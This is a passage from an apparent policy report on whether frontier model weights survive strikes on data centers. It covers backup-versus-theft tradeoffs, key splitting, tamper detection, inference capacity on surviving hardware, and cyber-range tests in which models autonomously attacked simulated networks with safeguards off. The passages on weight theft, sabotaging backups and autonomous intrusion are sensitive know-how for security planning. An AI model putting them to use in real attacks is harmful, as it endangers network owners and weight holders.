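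Yandex already had a system for shifting servers between running and training models. In an interview before the strikes, an executive said that traffic at night falls to about a tenth of its peak. Software therefore moves some servers to training in the evening and back to serving users in the morning. After losing three sites, Yandex probably had fewer idle servers at night, so keeping its assistant running may have slowed training further.

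Neither Yandex's statements nor the press coverage of them mentions a lost model. Yandex said that its payment service's account records were safe because it kept copies at several sites. In late October, however, some users of its file-storage service still could not reach all their files, as 360.ru (2026) reported, though Yandex said that access was gradually improving. Outsiders cannot tell whether Yandex lost training data, experiment records or an unfinished training run, since those losses would not affect the services that users see.

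### Ukraine

Russia began attacking data centers earlier, and since September 23 it has damaged or destroyed those of at least eight Ukrainian companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*. The article names five of the companies, including the hosting companies MiroHost and CityHost. Nobody has published a count of the servers or data lost. Some sites suspended operations, and one attack briefly cut off the internet for 100,000 households, according to The Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*, which cites Reuters.

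Some websites went offline only temporarily, which suggests their owners had copies or the servers survived. Mint adds that Ukrainian providers reportedly keep backups in the European Union. Russian companies have fewer options for storing backups abroad because Russian law requires many kinds of data to stay in the country. Ukraine is also moving some of its digital infrastructure underground.

The Ukrainian government moved much of its data abroad in 2022. Ukrainian law had kept government data out of public clouds until parliament changed the rules that February, about a week before Russia's full-scale invasion. An early Russian missile strike hit a government data center. In June, Microsoft reported that the government had kept its civil and military operations going by spreading its systems across data centers elsewhere in Europe.

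Some of the data traveled by road. Amazon sent rugged, suitcase-sized storage devices through Poland, and government staff copied files onto them. By the end of 2022, Amazon said it had helped move more than 10 petabytes, including data from ministries, universities and a large bank. The job took months. The 16-bit weights of the trillion-parameter example model would have taken up one five-thousandth as much space as that data.

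Of these cases, Ukraine's transfer best shows what a prepared government can do, because Ukraine moved the data before most of the damage occurred. Staff still had working buildings to copy from and a friendly country next door. A government that waited until its clusters were under attack might have neither.

### The government drive in Daejeon

On September 26, 2025, a fire broke out in a government data center in Daejeon, South Korea, while workers were moving lithium-ion batteries from its backup power supply. The fire destroyed 96 government systems. Operators shut down the rest of the center to protect it, which took hundreds of other systems offline.

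The destroyed systems included G-Drive, where civil servants stored their working documents. It held about 858 terabytes and had no backup outside the building. The government said the drive's large capacity and slow storage had made an external backup impractical. Most other systems at the center did have backups, and technicians restored most of the interrupted services over the following weeks and months.

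Staff could not recover the G-Drive files themselves, so they looked for copies on their own computers, in email and on paper. A separate system held many of the documents that officials had formally approved. The Ministry of Personnel Management was affected most because it had required its employees to keep all their work on the drive. Unlike the Gulf customers, staff had no warning and no time to copy anything. A single fire, with no weapon involved, destroyed the files because every complete copy was in the same building.

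### From customer data to frontier models

Size partly explains why a frontier model would likely fare differently from the data lost in these cases. The table compares the two largest collections of data with the files of the example one-trillion-parameter model. The transfer times again assume that the link carries nothing else.

| Data | Size | Time at 10 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the example model at 16 bits | 2 TB | 27 minutes |
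| Full training state of the example model | 14 TB | 3.1 hours |
| Daejeon's G-Drive | 858 TB | 7.9 days |
| Data Amazon helped to move out of Ukraine | 10,000 TB | 93 days |

South Korea's government could have copied G-Drive over such a link in little more than a week, if its storage could have supplied the data fast enough. Its reason for not doing so would hardly apply to a model's weights, which take up less than a four-hundredth of the space, but it could apply to a frontier program's other files. A 60-petabyte archive of every checkpoint from a 90-day run would be 70 times as large as G-Drive, and a developer might well decide that a second copy was too expensive.

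Cloud data and model weights also differ in who owns them. A cloud region holds the data of thousands of customers, some of whom will not pay for a distant backup, so an attack on a region is almost certain to destroy some data permanently. A model's weights have one owner, who knows that they are among its most valuable assets and needs to copy them only once after training ends. The losses in the Gulf therefore probably overstate the danger to a released model. They are a better guide to the danger to an unfinished training run, whose files keep changing.

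None of the damaged sites is known to have held the only copy of a frontier model. The Yandex case is the closest to a state losing its training machines, but Yandex's models were probably not at the frontier. Its domestic rival Sberbank says Russian developers are six to nine months behind American and Chinese ones. Yandex had also deployed its models widely before the strikes, so it probably had copies of the weights at several sites, whereas the developer of an unreleased model might not.

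The attackers also left much of the remaining infrastructure alone. Two of Yandex's large data centers survived, its domestic competitors had room for some of its customers, and Amazon's customers could move to regions on other continents. Yandex's computers may not have been the target in Sasovo, where the data center occupies part of a former machine-tool factory whose owner is under Western sanctions. A state that set out to stop a rival's AI program would probably choose its targets more carefully and strike more of them at once. The files could survive such an attack, as they did in Russia, but the rival would have fewer machines to run them on.

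## How can backups fail, and why not simply make more of them?

Keeping more copies of a model's weights makes them harder to destroy but easier to steal. To use a surviving copy, the owner also needs the decryption key, suitable chips and working software.

### What security standards advise

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organization RAND, makes the best-known case for keeping few copies. It draws on interviews with more than 30 experts and describes five levels of security. Level 3 should stop criminal groups and disloyal employees, and level 5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. From level 3 upward, the weights stay in a small number of centrally managed locations and only 20 people can copy them. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new copy. RAND reasons that a thief who finds one poorly guarded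 copy can ignore the security around the others. Some of the experts wanted no more than a few dozen people to have any access to the weights, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

At RAND's level 5, ordinary backups become almost impossible because no more than 50 GB a month may leave the isolated network that holds the weights. At that rate, copying out the 2 TB of 16-bit weights in the example one-trillion-parameter model would take 40 months, and copying out the 14 TB full training state would take 23 years. RAND makes an exception for weights that travel inside a sealed device that can run and fine-tune the model but cannot output its weights, though in 2024 RAND knew of no such device.

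RAND considered only theft. It called protecting a model's availability important but left it out of the study, so its advice does not account for the risk of losing the weights altogether.

A newer draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), does include availability among its aims. Written for a nonprofit task force, it sets out requirements for reaching level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though they do not necessarily endorse all of it. The standard keeps the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy a single facility. A developer may have enclaves at several sites but may not connect them directly by network. Large transfers between them must go on encrypted disks.

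This rule is easy to follow for a finished model, because one trip is enough. During training, it puts more work at risk. If a courier leaves once a day and takes 12 hours to reach the other site, an attack could erase up to 36 hours of work, or 1.7 percent of a 90-day run. Sending a copy over a fast network every half hour would reduce that maximum loss to 49 minutes.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes level 5 sites that only run finished models. RAND considered level 5 out of reach in 2024 but now believes developers could build these sites with proven technology. They would have limited connections, fixed software and tightly restricted access, so RAND recommends them mainly for national security and emergency response. The design is meant to keep weights secret and unaltered, but each site would also hold a complete model, so a few sites in different cities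 would provide well-guarded backups.

These documents describe goals, and current practice is probably looser. A separate RAND report, on protecting the research insights behind models, suggests that most frontier developers may already follow the measures at the lower levels. OpenAI said in October 2023 that it shared the weights of its unreleased models only with Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. But *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, reported that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' laptops, and predicted that developers would confine them to data centers. A forgotten copy on a laptop is a security risk, but it might also be the only copy outside the building, and stricter security would remove it.

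### How many copies to keep

A simple calculation shows the tradeoff. Suppose an attack destroys each copy with probability p, thieves steal each copy with probability q, and what happens to one copy has no effect on the others. With n copies:

- the probability of losing them all is pⁿ
- the probability that thieves get at least one is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The table uses p = 0.5 and q = 0.02. These values are illustrations, not estimates.

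| Copies | All copies lost (percent) | At least one stolen (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2 |
| 2 | 25 | 4 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 18 |
| 20 | 0.0001 | 33 |

Each new copy halves the remaining chance of total loss, so the first few copies help most. The risk of theft grows more steadily. Adding a fifth copy lowers the chance of total loss by 3.1 percentage points and raises the chance of theft by 1.8. A sixth lowers the chance of total loss by only 1.6 points and raises the chance of theft by another 1.8. An owner who considered loss and theft equally bad would stop at five copies, while one who considered loss ten times as bad would keep nine.

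The best number of copies also depends on how likely an attack is, because p matters only if an attack happens, while theft can also happen in peacetime. An owner that put the chance of an attack at 10 percent and considered the two outcomes equally bad would keep only two copies. If q is a yearly risk, the chance of theft also grows over time, and five copies kept for five years have a 40 percent chance of at least one theft.

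Against a capable state, q could be far above 0.02. RAND's experts estimated that the most capable states would have a better than 80 percent chance of winning an insider's cooperation at an arbitrary target through bribery or similar means. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report that concluded that neither AI companies nor existing data centers could keep weights safe from such states.

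A higher q does not always mean the owner should keep fewer copies. At q = 0.1, five copies have a 41 percent chance of at least one theft, and an owner who considered loss and theft equally bad would stop at three. But at q = 0.8, thieves would probably get the model even if there were only one copy, so further copies would add little to the risk of theft and still protect against loss.

Storing copies in safer places can help more than adding copies. At least one of three copies that each have a 10 percent chance of destruction is about as likely to survive as at least one of ten copies that each have a 50 percent chance. The risk that at least one copy is stolen is 5.9 percent with three copies and 18 percent with ten. But the owner still has to guard the safer places, and a remote site with few staff may be easier to rob.

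### Failures that affect every copy

One event can make every copy unusable. The developer may have encrypted them all with the same key, or given one administrator the power to delete them all. The copies may also be in the same region, like the data that Amazon's customers lost in Bahrain.

If c is the probability of such a shared failure, the chance of losing everything becomes c + (1 − c)pⁿ. With c = 0.02 and the earlier value of p, that chance is 5.1 percent for five copies, 2.1 percent for ten and 2.0 percent for twenty. More copies can never bring it below 2 percent. An owner with ten copies would reduce its risk far more by halving c, which would nearly halve the risk, than by making ten more copies.

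To lower c, the owner has to make the copies differ. It can give them different administrators and storage systems, so that one mistake or software fault cannot reach them all. Thiergart and colleagues apply the same idea to the links between sites, where they require at least two encryption devices from different suppliers. They also require two people to approve critical operations on the weights. But these measures give more people and suppliers some contact with the weights, and a rival could try to recruit or compromise any of them.

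### Lost keys

An owner who has lost the key can't run the model on the encrypted weights. Anthropic explains in a paper on protecting models in use that chips must compute on fully decrypted weights, because methods for computing on encrypted ones are not yet practical for AI models.

RAND deliberately accepts this danger at its level 5, which rules out any backup method for recovering a key. If the holders lose the key, the data are "lost forever". A recovery method would help the owner after an attack, but a thief could try to use it at any time.

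Encryption also makes it safer to keep many copies, because a thief needs the key as well as the files. The owner can spread encrypted files widely and concentrate on guarding the key, which is only a few dozen bytes long. It can also split the key into shares held by different people, so that a set number of shares rebuilds the key and fewer reveal nothing. Thiergart and colleagues suggest such "split knowledge" as one way to enforce approval by two people.

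The table compares three ways of dividing a key among five people, assuming that an attack destroys each person's copy or share with probability 0.5 and that thieves get each one with probability 0.02.

| What the five people hold | Key lost (percent) | Key stolen (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole key each | 3.1 | 9.6 |
| One share each, any two rebuild the key | 19 | 0.4 |
| One share each, any three rebuild the key | 50 | Less than 0.01 |

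Splitting the key makes theft much less likely but loss more likely. The owner can offset the added risk of loss by having the holders live and work far from any likely target, which is easy because the shares are so small. If the chance of losing each share falls to 10 percent, the arrangement that needs three shares fails less than 1 percent of the time. But a rival might bribe or threaten any of the holders, and at least three of them must be able to reach one another after an attack.

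### Weights tied to particular chips

Some security measures make a copy readable only by the chip that holds its key. At RAND's level 4, a protected area inside the chip creates the key and never releases it. A thief who copies the disk can't read it, but if an attack destroys the chip, neither can the owner, even if the disk is undamaged.

The sealed devices RAND proposed for level 5 could cause the same difficulty. RAND left open whether and how an owner should be able to copy weights between devices. Thiergart and colleagues also want chips to detect tampering, and say the response may include erasing sensitive data. Damage to the building might conceivably trigger that response, which would be serious if the chips held the only key.

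One remedy is to keep an offline copy whose key exists outside any chip. This weakens the protection, because people with access to the key can steal or reveal it. Another is to prepare protected chips at a second site and load the weights onto them before any attack. The keys then stay inside the hardware, but the owner has to guard another site and pay for chips that may do little in peacetime.

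### Missing software

Running the surviving weights also requires serving code and a tokenizer, the file that converts text into the numbers a model processes. With the wrong tokenizer, the model receives the wrong numbers and produces nonsense.

Staff could rebuild lost software, given time. RAND notes that a model's architecture (the structure of its network) takes up little space, that many employees know it, and that an outsider might be able to infer it from the weights. In a weight enclave, staff would also need the keys that certify software as approved, because the chips there run only approved software.

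The developer can avoid the delay by storing everything needed to run the model beside the weights, but that would also help a thief. Storing the software elsewhere keeps it from someone who steals the weights, but then the developer can run the model only if both sites survive. Because the software is small, the developer can reduce that risk by keeping more copies of it than of the weights.

### Corruption and tampering

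Disks and network equipment occasionally change a bit without reporting an error. Most of these changes would not noticeably affect a model with a trillion weights, but a change in the part of a number that sets its scale can make a single weight enormous and spoil the output. If backup software then copies the damaged file over the good ones, every copy has the same fault.

Checksums detect these errors. A checksum is a short number calculated from the whole file, and almost any change to the file produces a different one. The developer records it when saving the file and recalculates it later to see whether it still matches. The checksum reveals practically nothing about the weights, and staff can check an encrypted copy without the key. To repair the damage, the developer also needs an older copy that the software has not overwritten.

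An enemy might also alter the files on purpose. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, lists covert operations that degrade training runs among the possible forms of sabotage. A state planning to attack a cluster would have reason to corrupt the backups first, quietly enough that the owner found out only after the attack.

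A checksum stored next to the file gives little protection against tampering, because an intruder who can change one can probably change the other. For software that protects the weights, RAND recommends a "gold image", a read-only reference copy that staff frequently compare with the software in use, and it suggests extending the method to other parts of the system. A developer could do the same for weights by keeping an offline copy on media that nobody can overwrite and giving the checksums to someone who has no access to that copy. A remote intruder could not reach the offline copy, but somebody could carry it away, so it needs encryption and guards.

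Checksums can't reveal tampering that happened before the developer recorded them. If a saboteur damaged the model during training, the checksum would only confirm that the backup was a faithful copy of the damaged model. The developer would have to test how the model behaves and keep checkpoints from before the damage. Those checkpoints increase the risk of theft, since one from late in a run may be nearly as good as the finished model.

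### Restores that nobody has practiced

After the fire in Daejeon, South Korean technicians needed weeks or months to restore many services that did have backups. A frontier developer could face similar delays if it had never tried to restore its model at another site.

In a test restore, staff fetch a backup, gather the key holders, decrypt the weights on chips at the reserve site and ask the model a fixed set of questions. They then compare its answers with those recorded earlier. The test can reveal a missing program, an expired certificate or a key holder who has left the company.

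A test also shows whether the approval rules work in an emergency. RAND's level 3 requires a security review before any sensitive action, and at level 5, staff must not break the security rules even when the system is down. After an attack, the people who must approve a new copy could be injured or out of contact. The owner can name deputies and write emergency rules in advance, but an impostor might try to exploit these arrangements.

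Each test restore temporarily puts decrypted weights in another place and shows more people where the backups are. A developer could limit this by practicing mostly with an older model in the same format and only rarely with its best model. With the older model, it would find most faults in its equipment and procedures, but not faults in the best model's own files or keys.

### What a theft changes

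An owner whose model is stolen keeps its copy and can run the model as before, but it no longer has the model to itself and cannot undo that. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

A stolen copy is normally in another country, so it also survives an attack on the owner's clusters. If the attacking state had stolen the weights beforehand, both sides would have the same model, but the attacker would have more chips to run it on and intact clusters to improve it. An owner that feared this outcome most might reasonably keep fewer backups and accept a greater risk of losing the model altogether.

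A stolen copy of the model would not help an owner whose backups failed, because a rival would have no reason to return it. But if the model had leaked publicly, the owner could download it.

A stolen model does less harm as newer models overtake it. A developer can therefore more safely keep many copies of its older models, but will want to keep its newest one in very few places.

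## How much can a surviving model do on the hardware that is left?

An owner who still has the weights, the key and the serving software can run the model on any machine with enough memory. The number of tasks the model can work on at once depends on how many chips survive, how much memory they have and how fast they can read it.

### What a running model needs

A language model handles a request in two stages. It first processes the prompt, and the chips can work on all of the prompt's tokens together, so their calculating speed usually limits how fast this stage runs. The model then writes its answer one token at a time. For every new token, the chips have to read weights from memory again, which usually takes longer than the calculation.

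A server therefore generates text for many conversations at once. After reading a weight, it can use it to compute the next token of every conversation, so each extra conversation adds little reading time. A server handling only one conversation leaves most of its capacity idle.

Each conversation also needs its own memory. The model stores intermediate results for every token it has processed so that it does not have to reprocess the whole text for each new one. This store, called the key-value cache, grows with the length of the conversation. The memory left after loading the weights limits how many conversations a server can hold.

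Mixture-of-experts models need even more simultaneous conversations to keep all their experts busy. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Primer*. Each layer uses 8 of its 256 experts per token, so an average expert handles only one token in 32.

DeepSeek gets around this by spreading the model over many servers. *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), which reproduces the company's account of its own service, describes using groups of 18 servers, with eight chips each, to write answers. Each chip holds a few experts per layer and handles work for them from the whole group, so the group can do more than 18 separate servers could. The servers need fast links because tokens move to different chips at every layer, as Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains.

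Suppose the trillion-parameter example model uses 50 billion parameters per token, which takes about 100 billion FLOP. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) lists Nvidia's H800 chip, which DeepSeek used, at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. A server with eight H800s could in theory produce 158,000 tokens a second, but real servers are much slower. DeepSeek's servers each generated about 14,800 tokens a second, according to Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. DeepSeek's model has 37 billion active parameters, so this was about 7 percent of the chips' theoretical speed.

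Chips that are poor for training can therefore still be good at running models. Nvidia's H20, designed to comply with American export limits, calculates at 15 percent of the H800's speed, but it has 20 percent more memory and reads it 19 percent faster. Eight H20s can do about twice as many operations a second as DeepSeek's servers needed to generate text. Processing long prompts would be slow, because that stage depends on calculating speed.

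### Fitting the model into memory

The table shows whether the example model fits on one server of eight chips, and how much memory that leaves for conversations. The last column is for a model five times larger, with 5 trillion parameters, 250 billion of them active.

| Chips in the server | Total memory | Example model at 4 bits | Example model at 8 bits | Five times larger, at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
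| H100 or H800 (80 GB) | 0.64 TB | Fits, 0.14 TB left | Needs two servers | Needs five servers |
| H200 (141 GB) | 1.1 TB | Fits, 0.6 TB left | Fits, 0.1 TB left | Needs three servers |
| B200 (192 GB) | 1.5 TB | Fits, 1 TB left | Fits, 0.5 TB left | Needs two servers |
| B300 (288 GB) | 2.3 TB | Fits, 1.8 TB left | Fits, 1.3 TB left | Needs two servers |

SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* reports that eight B300 chips running the 1.6-trillion-parameter model had room for about 43 million tokens of key-value cache, while eight B200 chips had room for 22 million. The B300 server has about 0.77 TB more memory, which implies that each token takes up roughly 37 kilobytes.

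If the example model had an equally compact cache, the 0.14 TB of memory left on the oldest server would hold about 3.8 million tokens. That is enough for 760 chats of 5,000 tokens or 34 long agent sessions of 112,000 tokens, in which the model works through a task in many steps using tools such as a code editor. The real numbers would be lower because the serving software also needs some of this memory.

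The largest models no longer fit on one recent server. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, note that Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is too big for a server with eight B200 chips. They put it in the same size range as Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5. If they are right, the owner of a leading model in 2026 would need at least two linked B200 servers to run it.

#### What fewer bits cost

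Quantization saves memory by rounding the weights. An 8-bit number can take 256 different values, a 4-bit number 16 and a 2-bit number only 4, so rounding errors grow quickly as the number of bits falls. Developers limit these errors by giving each small block of weights its own scaling factor and by keeping the most sensitive parts at higher precision. They can also round the weights during training, so the model learns to tolerate the errors.

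In early 2025, DeepSeek served its models at the same precision it had used in training, mostly 8 bits, to protect the quality of the answers. Four bits has since become common. SemiAnalysis runs V4 Pro at 4 bits in its speed benchmark, which checks the accuracy of every run. Moonshot distributes Kimi K3 at 4 bits, so K3's near-frontier test scores presumably come from a 4-bit model. These examples are good evidence that a developer can build a strong 4-bit model, but weaker evidence that a model trained at 16 bits would stay strong if its owner had to compress it in a hurry after an attack.

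A small loss of quality could also matter more in long tasks than in short tests. Suppose a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time and quantization lowers that to 98 percent. A test of single steps would barely show the change, but the chance of completing 100 steps without an error would fall from 37 to 13 percent. The real effect is probably smaller, because agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes. An owner could measure it in peacetime by testing the quantized model on long tasks.

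#### Workstations and mixed hardware

A machine without AI chips can also run the example model, but slowly. At 4 bits, the model's weights fit into 768 GB of ordinary memory, which some workstations and many standard servers can hold. A fast single-processor machine reads about 460 GB a second from memory. For each token, it must read the 50 billion active parameters, which take up 25 GB, so it could write at most 18 tokens a second for one conversation.

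Long prompts would be a bigger problem. At 10 trillion operations a second, a plausible speed for such a machine, a prompt of 100,000 tokens would take about 17 minutes to process. The machine would be usable for short questions or for work that can run overnight, but an agent that keeps reading new files would spend most of its time waiting.

An owner could also divide the model among several machines, each holding some of its layers. Little data passes between them for each token, but the delays add up. If each token crosses ten links that take 20 milliseconds each, a conversation cannot go faster than 5 tokens a second. The machines can process other conversations in the meantime, so total output need not fall as far. The slowest machine limits the speed of the whole chain, and if any machine fails, the chain stops.

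### How many agents the surviving servers can run

DeepSeek reported that over a full day in February 2025, its models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens on an average of 227 servers, each with eight H800 chips. That comes to about 8,600 output tokens per server per second, which is lower than the 14,800 above because some servers only processed prompts.

The example model needs about a third more computation per token than DeepSeek's, so the same server would generate about 6,300 tokens a second. DeepSeek's users received 20 to 22 tokens a second, and at that speed the server could handle about 300 conversations at once.

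Independent tests suggest that DeepSeek's figures are realistic. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens a second per server when running the company's model on 12 servers of eight H100 chips each. The developers of vLLM, a widely used serving program, raised the speed of DeepSeek's model from about 1,500 to 2,200 tokens a second per H200 chip through software changes alone.

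These figures mostly describe chats, with about 5,000 tokens in the cache on average. Agents need much more. Quilici and colleagues replayed coding-agent sessions in which the median request to V4 Pro contained 88,000 tokens, and they say such work now dominates AI traffic.

Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test of how many coding agents a system can run at an acceptable speed. The test uses DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, almost the same number as the example model. NVIDIA reports results of 57.5 agents per chip for its GB300 system and 1.4 for the older H200. At those rates, eight GB300 chips would run 460 agents, and eight H200s would run about 11.

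The difference between the chips themselves is probably smaller than that. NVIDIA tuned the GB300 setup, whereas Artificial Analysis built the H200 setup and cautions that it may have more room for improvement. The GB300 also benefits from fast links between the 72 chips in a rack. In tests by Quilici and colleagues, eight B300 chips handled 384 agent sessions and eight B200 chips handled 196, but the testers chose these loads, which were not the chips' maximum.

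The next table multiplies these figures by the number of surviving servers. For the larger model, it assumes that five times as much work per token means one fifth as many agents.

| Type of work and server | Model | 1 server | 100 servers | 10,000 servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long agent sessions, eight H200 chips | Example | 11 | 1,100 | 110,000 |
| | Five times larger | Does not fit | 220 | 22,000 |
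| Chats and short tasks, eight H800 chips | Example | 300 | 30,000 | 3 million |
| | Five times larger | Does not fit | 6,000 | 600,000 |
| Long agent sessions, eight GB300 chips | Example | 460 | 46,000 | 4.6 million |
| | Five times larger | Does not fit | 9,200 | 920,000 |

The single-server figures in the H800 and GB300 rows are optimistic because they are based on measurements from large linked groups. The H200 rows are probably too low for the example model, which has fewer parameters than V4 Pro and would leave more memory free. Even one server is worth having, because at twenty tokens a second each agent writes about 900 words a minute, much faster than a person, whatever the quality of its work.

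The owner can also run fewer, faster agents for urgent tasks, but each chip then processes fewer tokens in total. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* measured 1,905 tokens a second per chip, counting input and output together, when each user received 100 tokens a second. When each user received 200, the chip's throughput fell by about nine tenths, to 208.

### Moving to another kind of chip

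The surviving chips may not be the kind the owner normally uses. A company that lost its Nvidia servers might still have access to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, and a Chinese developer might have to rely on Huawei's Ascend. The weights are only numbers, so software can convert them for any of these chips. The serving code is harder to move because its speed depends on kernels, short programs that engineers write for one chip design and often for one model.

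The release of Kimi K3 illustrates the difficulty. On AMD's MI355X chips, the model handled short conversations on the first day, but Quilici and colleagues found that long agent sessions were unusable in the first week with the standard version of vLLM. With AMD's own software, the chips later beat a GB300 rack on performance per dollar at some speeds.

A model can be hard to run even on an older chip from the same company. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* reports that Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, had trouble running K3, partly because of the model's size and partly because nobody had yet written the kernels it needed. The same chips had run an earlier DeepSeek model well for a long time.

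K3 was public, so engineers at many companies could work on it. A secret model's developer would have to do the same work alone, possibly after losing staff and test machines. Once the model ran at all, the remaining engineers could use it to help write and test code. Anthropic already runs Claude on Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, so it would have much less to do. Any other developer can get the same protection by keeping a tested version of its model for a second type of chip.

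### Tasks that need one good run

Some tasks, such as breaking into a particular network, need the model to succeed only once. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how much computing such a break-in takes, using cyber ranges it builds, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack without human help.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers a cyber range called "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a later version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10.

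AISI's hardest range, "Zero Energy", has stronger defenses, and its designers planted no route for the attacker to find. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, probably for its fastest run.

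A single surviving server could do this work. One server processes about 2.5 billion input and output tokens a day at the rate in DeepSeek's disclosure, adjusted for the example model. A run of 73.1 million tokens would use about 42 minutes of that capacity, or about three and a half hours if Astra were five times larger than the example model.

An owner with few chips can also make repeated attempts. If each attempt independently has a 30 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 83 percent with five attempts and 97 percent with ten. Against a real target, a failed attempt might alert the defenders and spoil the next one.

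Limiting the tokens a model can use per attempt would be a poor way to save computing. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. On that pattern, cutting the budget from 50 million tokens to 5 million would lower the success rate to about 12 percent. AISI's runs with 50 million tokens cost only about $10 on average, so even an owner with very little hardware could use the full budget for its most important tasks.

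The ranges were easier to attack than a defended network. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers but no people watching for intruders, and some of Windows' security features were off. A fault in the range's router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not show that a model could evade a capable security team. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

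The models' safeguards were off too, but a state that holds the weights could remove them itself. Even a state that had lost its best weights would not be far behind in this field, because it could use an open-weight model. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in its tests, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months.

Defenders can use the same ability. AISI reports that in another of its projects, a frontier model found a chain of five steps that would have let an ordinary user reach other people's data, and the tokens cost less than £150. A state recovering from an attack could use one server to search its remaining systems for similar weaknesses.

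### Work that needs many runs

Research, administration and most of the economy benefit from a model in proportion to how much work it does. One excellent answer does not help a tax office with millions of letters to process. The table shows how many servers different amounts of work would need, based on DeepSeek's throughput on H800 chips. By that measure, one server running the example model generates about 550 million tokens a day.

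| Work | Tokens written per day | Servers, example model | Servers, model five times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 research agents writing without a break | 1.7 billion | 3 | 16 |
| A 1,000-token answer for each of 50 million citizens | 50 billion | 90 | 460 |
| 1 million tokens for each of 30 million office workers | 30 trillion | 55,000 | 270,000 |

A state that kept a few hundred servers could run the workloads in the first two rows. Agents with long sessions would need more servers, especially with older chips. The third row would take more than 400,000 chips even for the example model, and over 2 million for the larger one. A state that lost most of its hardware could therefore still give every citizen a short answer a day, but could not run an agent for every office worker.

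The amount of hardware that research needs depends on the field. A mathematical proof or a new chip design, like a cyberattack, may need only one good run. In many other fields, progress depends on trying many ideas, and the agents also need laboratories or computers to test them. A thousand agents doing AI research might run on a few servers but still have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

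### When the strike also hits inference sites, power or networks

If an attack also destroys sites that serve the model, the number of agents falls roughly in proportion to the number of chips. When few chips remain, it drops more suddenly. Ten older servers in one building can run two copies of the five-times-larger model. If only four of those servers remain, the 4-bit weights leave almost no memory for conversations. The owner would then have to compress the model further or switch to a smaller one.

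Power limits large services much more than small ones. NVIDIA's results imply that each H200 chip draws about 540 watts under this load, so the eight in a server draw 4.3 kilowatts. The rest of the server and its cooling add several more kilowatts, but a small diesel generator could still supply the total. A hundred such servers would need up to about a megawatt. Ten thousand would need roughly 100 megawatts, which few sites could supply for long without the grid.

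When electricity is scarce, which chips survive also matters a great deal. NVIDIA gives 61,400 agents per megawatt for the GB300 and 2,600 for the H200. Artificial Analysis measures only the chips' own power use, so an owner with 10 megawatts for the chips alone could run about 614,000 agents on GB300s or 26,000 on H200s. Better software would probably narrow the gap.

Chat services can tolerate considerable damage to the outside network because text takes little bandwidth. Three million conversations, each producing 20 tokens a second, would together send about 2 gigabits a second. A satellite connection could carry the output of a few servers. If an attack cuts every connection, people at the site can still use the model, but its agents can work only with the files and tools already there, so they could not attack a distant network or run machines in another city.

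The links between servers inside a site carry far more data than that. If they fail, each server has to work alone. The example model would still run on every server, with fewer agents on each, but a model that needs several servers would stop until technicians restored the links.

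## Can a surviving model be improved without a large cluster?

The surviving servers that run a model can also train it further. Teaching it a narrow skill takes only a few of them. The reinforcement learning behind recent frontier models takes far more servers, but most of that work is inference, which separate sites can share.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a fairly small set of examples. For instance, an engineer who wants the model to process a new customs form collects several thousand requests with correct responses. As in pretraining, the training program then adjusts the weights to raise the probability the model gives to each correct next token of the response. After enough examples, the model can handle new requests of this kind.

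The trillion-parameter example model uses 50 billion parameters per token, so training it on 100 million tokens of examples would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Sixteen chips that each sustain 100 trillion operations a second would finish in about five hours.

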